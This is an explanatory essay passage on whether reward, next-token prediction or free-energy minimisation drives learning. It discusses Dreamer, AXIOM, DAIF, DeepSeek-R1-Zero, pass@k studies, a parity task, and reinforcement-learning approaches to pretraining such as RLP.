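Another experiment tested which objective mattered more to what the agent learned about its world. On 14 tasks, it stopped either the reward signals or the reconstruction of observations from shaping the world model's internal representations. Performance depended mostly on reconstruction, which is unusual for a reinforcement-learning agent. The experiment doesn't show that prediction would have been enough, because the actor still learned from reward in both conditions, and without reward nothing would have trained it to seek diamonds rather than dirt.

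The later Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) separates the stages completely. It first learns to predict Minecraft videos, only a small share of which need to include the player's actions. It then learns to imitate the players and predict rewards. Finally, it practises inside its own world model to get more reward, with a KL penalty that keeps it close to the behaviour it learned by imitation. It was the first agent to get diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, by learning only from recordings and never playing the real game during training.

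DreamerV3's world model has a connection to free energy as well. Let $x$ be the latest observation, $z$ the network's compressed description of it and $h$ a summary of what came before. Leaving out the terms for reward and the end of an episode, training lowers roughly

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(x \mid z, h)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x, h) \,\|\, p(z \mid h)\big).$$

DreamerV3, one of the best-known reinforcement-learning agents, learns about the world by reducing a loss very close to variational free energy, which is inaccuracy plus complexity. Its loss weights the terms differently and ignores a KL divergence below 1 nat.

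### Free energy on small games: AXIOM

In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins and other supporters of active inference used DreamerV3 as the baseline for an active-inference agent on ten simple video games in which coloured shapes fall, bounce and collide. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game from the pixels on the screen.

AXIOM, which has no neural network, groups pixels into objects, sorts the objects into types and keeps a list of simple motions, such as falling or sliding. It also learns which motion or reward follows when objects come near each other. If nothing in its model explains a new event well, it adds a component, and every 500 frames it tries to merge similar components. It updates its model by lowering variational free energy.

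The average total scores over ten runs were as follows:

| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without information gain | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −55 |

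AXIOM did better than DreamerV3 in seven games, often by a wide margin, tied in one and did worse in two. Heins and colleagues describe its scores as higher or on par in every game, which is hard to reconcile with its result in the game Cross. AXIOM used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with DreamerV3's 420 million, and learned a game in about half an hour, compared with two and a half hours for DreamerV3.

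These results are impressive, but they say little about free energy as a source of goals. The game supplies a reward $r$ at each step, and AXIOM scores a plan by adding up

$$\gamma^t\,\big(r_t + 0.1 \times \text{information gain}_t\big)$$

over the next 32 steps. It is therefore a reward maximiser with a bonus for curiosity. In eight of the ten games, its average score was higher without the bonus, although many of these differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Heins and colleagues explain that the bonus can draw the agent towards states that are informative but carry a penalty.

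Most of AXIOM's advantage probably comes from its built-in assumptions that the world consists of objects, and that these move in simple ways and affect each other when they are close. DreamerV3 has to learn this from pixels. Heins and colleagues call these hand-made assumptions the main limitation of their work, and they confirmed that the rival agents improved with more training on the games they had been failing. Both AXIOM and DreamerV3 also learn a model by lowering a form of free energy and choose actions mainly by reward, so comparing them can't show whether reward maximisation or free-energy minimisation is the better objective.

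### Active inference at a larger scale

In *Distributional Active Inference*, Akgül, Baykal and colleagues (2026) tested active inference on harder tasks. They write that the approach had not yet delivered major practical gains over the best reinforcement learning. Their agent, DAIF, extends distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. This distinguishes an action that always earns 5 from one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability, even though their averages are the same. DAIF adds a compressed internal description that groups situations with similar futures.

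They compared DAIF with several reinforcement-learning agents on 19 tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, some of them soft robots. The most informative rival, DTD3, was the same agent without the active-inference component. For final performance, the average ranks (where 1 is best) were:

| Tasks | DAIF | DTD3 | Best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with soft robots | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
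| 7 with jointed bodies | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| 5 controlled from images | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

DAIF took about 12% more computing time than DTD3. Ranks don't show how large the improvements were, but the comparison with DTD3 is good evidence that the added component helps. In a simpler test, the component helped only when a two-dimensional map had a hidden one-dimensional structure that the agent could use. This suggests that DAIF does well because of how it compresses its observations.

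DAIF's goal still comes from reward. Akgül and colleagues define the goal distribution as proportional to the exponential of the return, so taking its logarithm recovers the return. They acknowledge that DAIF has no explicit expected-free-energy objective and no separate bonus for information. Calling it active inference is reasonable given how they derived it, but DAIF can't show that an agent could manage without a supplied reward.

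*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) argues that active inference avoids a separate stage of reward design, because the agent's preferences are part of its generative model. Someone still has to choose those preferences, and Torresan and colleagues treat that choice as a form of reward design.

### What reward adds to a base model

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained by reinforcement learning directly after next-token training, without the usual step of training on worked examples in between. DeepSeek gave the base model problems in mathematics and coding, and rewarded it for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in a set format. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its own work. But the answers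 were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek added worked examples to the training of the main R1 model.

R1-Zero's base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of text before reinforcement learning began, although R1-Zero is sometimes described as pure reinforcement learning. Without that pretraining, the reward would have been useless. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{50}$ attempts, so it would never earn its first reward.

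This raises the question of whether reward gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. In "Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Models trained with reward did better when $k$ was small, but their base models caught up and overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. An invented example shows how this can happen:

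| | Problems it can solve | Chance per attempt on those | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 80 of 100 | 5% | 4% | 80% |
| After training with reward | 60 of 100 | 90% | 54% | 60% |

Training with reward has made the second model far more useful but has also narrowed what it can do. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already do the reasoning seen in their reward-trained versions.

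Other findings from 2025 support this. Zichen Liu and colleagues reported that DeepSeek's base model already reconsidered its answers before any reinforcement learning. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so they must have brought out an ability the model already had. They worked poorly on other families of models.

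Critics replied that pass@k gives too much credit for luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted a solution only if its reasoning was also correct, and found that training with reward then helped even when $k$ was large. Yue and colleagues, though, had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found valid reasoning for most of them. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model with reward for much longer than usual. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model never solved, however many attempts they gave it in their tests.

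The distinction between sharpening and adding also becomes less clear for long problems. If a solution takes ten steps and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will produce the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve the long problem about 35% of the time. The solution is then new for practical purposes, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

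### A task where prediction needs far more data

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task simple enough to show why reward helps. A network is given 50 binary digits and must output whether the number of ones is odd or even. Changing any one digit changes the answer, so a network that uses only some of the digits does no better than chance. A running tally makes the task easy, because each step depends only on the previous result and the next digit. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training examples included the tally and the rest gave only the answer.

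After about ten million examples of next-token training, the network still did no better than chance when it always chose the most probable next token. When it sampled from its probabilities instead, it wrote a tally a quarter of the time, the same share as in its training data, and got those answers right. It guessed the rest of the time and was right on half of those, so its overall accuracy was 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5, or 62.5%.

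The most probable output stayed at chance because a tally's first entry is the first digit, and half of the short answers happen to match that digit. After writing a matching digit, the network has 0.25 of its probability on continuing the tally and 0.375 on stopping, so it stops. Continuing becomes more probable only when tallies make up more than a third of the data, and Tsilivis and colleagues found the same threshold in their experiments.

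Rewarding correct answers changes this balance quickly. Tallies are always right and guesses are right half the time, so each round of training on only the correct answers doubles the odds of a tally. The first round raises the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, so tallies make up 40% of the network's answers, which is above the threshold. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% with a tiny fraction as much data as the first stage used. Even if only one example in a million contained a tally, 19 doublings would be enough, provided the network made enough attempts to produce some tallies at the start.

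With 11 or 12 digits, next-token training alone eventually solved the task. Prediction can therefore produce the ability, but longer inputs require an unreasonable amount of data. The example also gives some support to Yue and colleagues, because a majority vote among 101 answers sampled from the network before any reward would be right more than 99% of the time. Tsilivis and colleagues assumed that the data contained some correct demonstrations, so their result doesn't show that reward can discover a method that no one has written down.

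### Rewarding a model for predicting well

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to improve next-token prediction. The model writes out some reasoning before it predicts the next token, and receives a reward of 1 if the prediction is correct. Any text can then supply problems with known answers. On the hardest tokens in a set of mathematics solutions, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the score rose from 68.9% to 71.1%.

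These gains don't show that the method could replace ordinary next-token training. Dong and colleagues started with a model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers and trained it on only 4,428 mathematics problems and their solutions. When they instead gave the same starting model ordinary next-token training on that text, its score on a set of reasoning problems fell from 51.2% to 10.7%, so the comparison used a weak baseline. Unlike the usual loss, a reward of 1 for each correct guess also teaches the model only which token is most likely, not how likely the others are, as in the feeder example.

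Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a reward that keeps the probabilities. If $x$ is the next token, the reward for a piece of reasoning is

$$r = \ln p(x \mid \text{text so far, reasoning}) - \ln \bar p(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

where $\bar p$ comes from a slightly older average of the model, which predicts without reasoning first. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 40%, it earns $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Reasoning that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward. On average, the reward equals the reduction in cross-entropy, so a model that maximises it is learning to think in ways that make text less surprising.

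They applied this to a Qwen3 base model with 1.7 billion parameters. These are its average scores on a set of mathematics and science tests:

| Training | Before the later stages | After the later stages |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| More next-token training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

RLP kept about half of its lead after all three versions went through the same later stages, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP also stayed ahead when ordinary training used 35 times as much text to match the computation RLP used. A larger model, with 12 billion parameters, improved from 42.8% to 61.3%, but after the later stages it was slightly behind on the science tests under one of the two scoring methods.

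RLP is hard to classify as reward maximisation or prediction. It improves predictive accuracy, but it does so by having the model choose its reasoning and reinforcing the choices that lead to better predictions. Sutton's complaint that next-token prediction gives a model nothing to achieve applies less well to RLP, because the model's reasoning affects how well it predicts, although it can't affect the text being predicted.

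### How developers train the strongest models

The strongest models of 2026 combine these objectives. Accounts by OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan indicate that developers start with a base model and build on it with other methods, including reinforcement learning. Each stage also contains more than one objective. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists training data from public web pages, contractors and users, along with text the company generated. It then describes training with human feedback, on written principles and for particular character traits. The text contains what people produced while pursuing their own goals, the reward comes from several sources that people keep revising, and a KL penalty, where developers use one, makes the combined objective a form of free energy. Defenders of each of the three theories can therefore cite the same model as a success.

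Changing one ingredient at a time would be more informative. At the scale of commercial models, the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 comes closest to this. It is good evidence that reward adds something useful, but it doesn't show what the same reward would have achieved without a base model, which wasn't tested with R1-Zero either.
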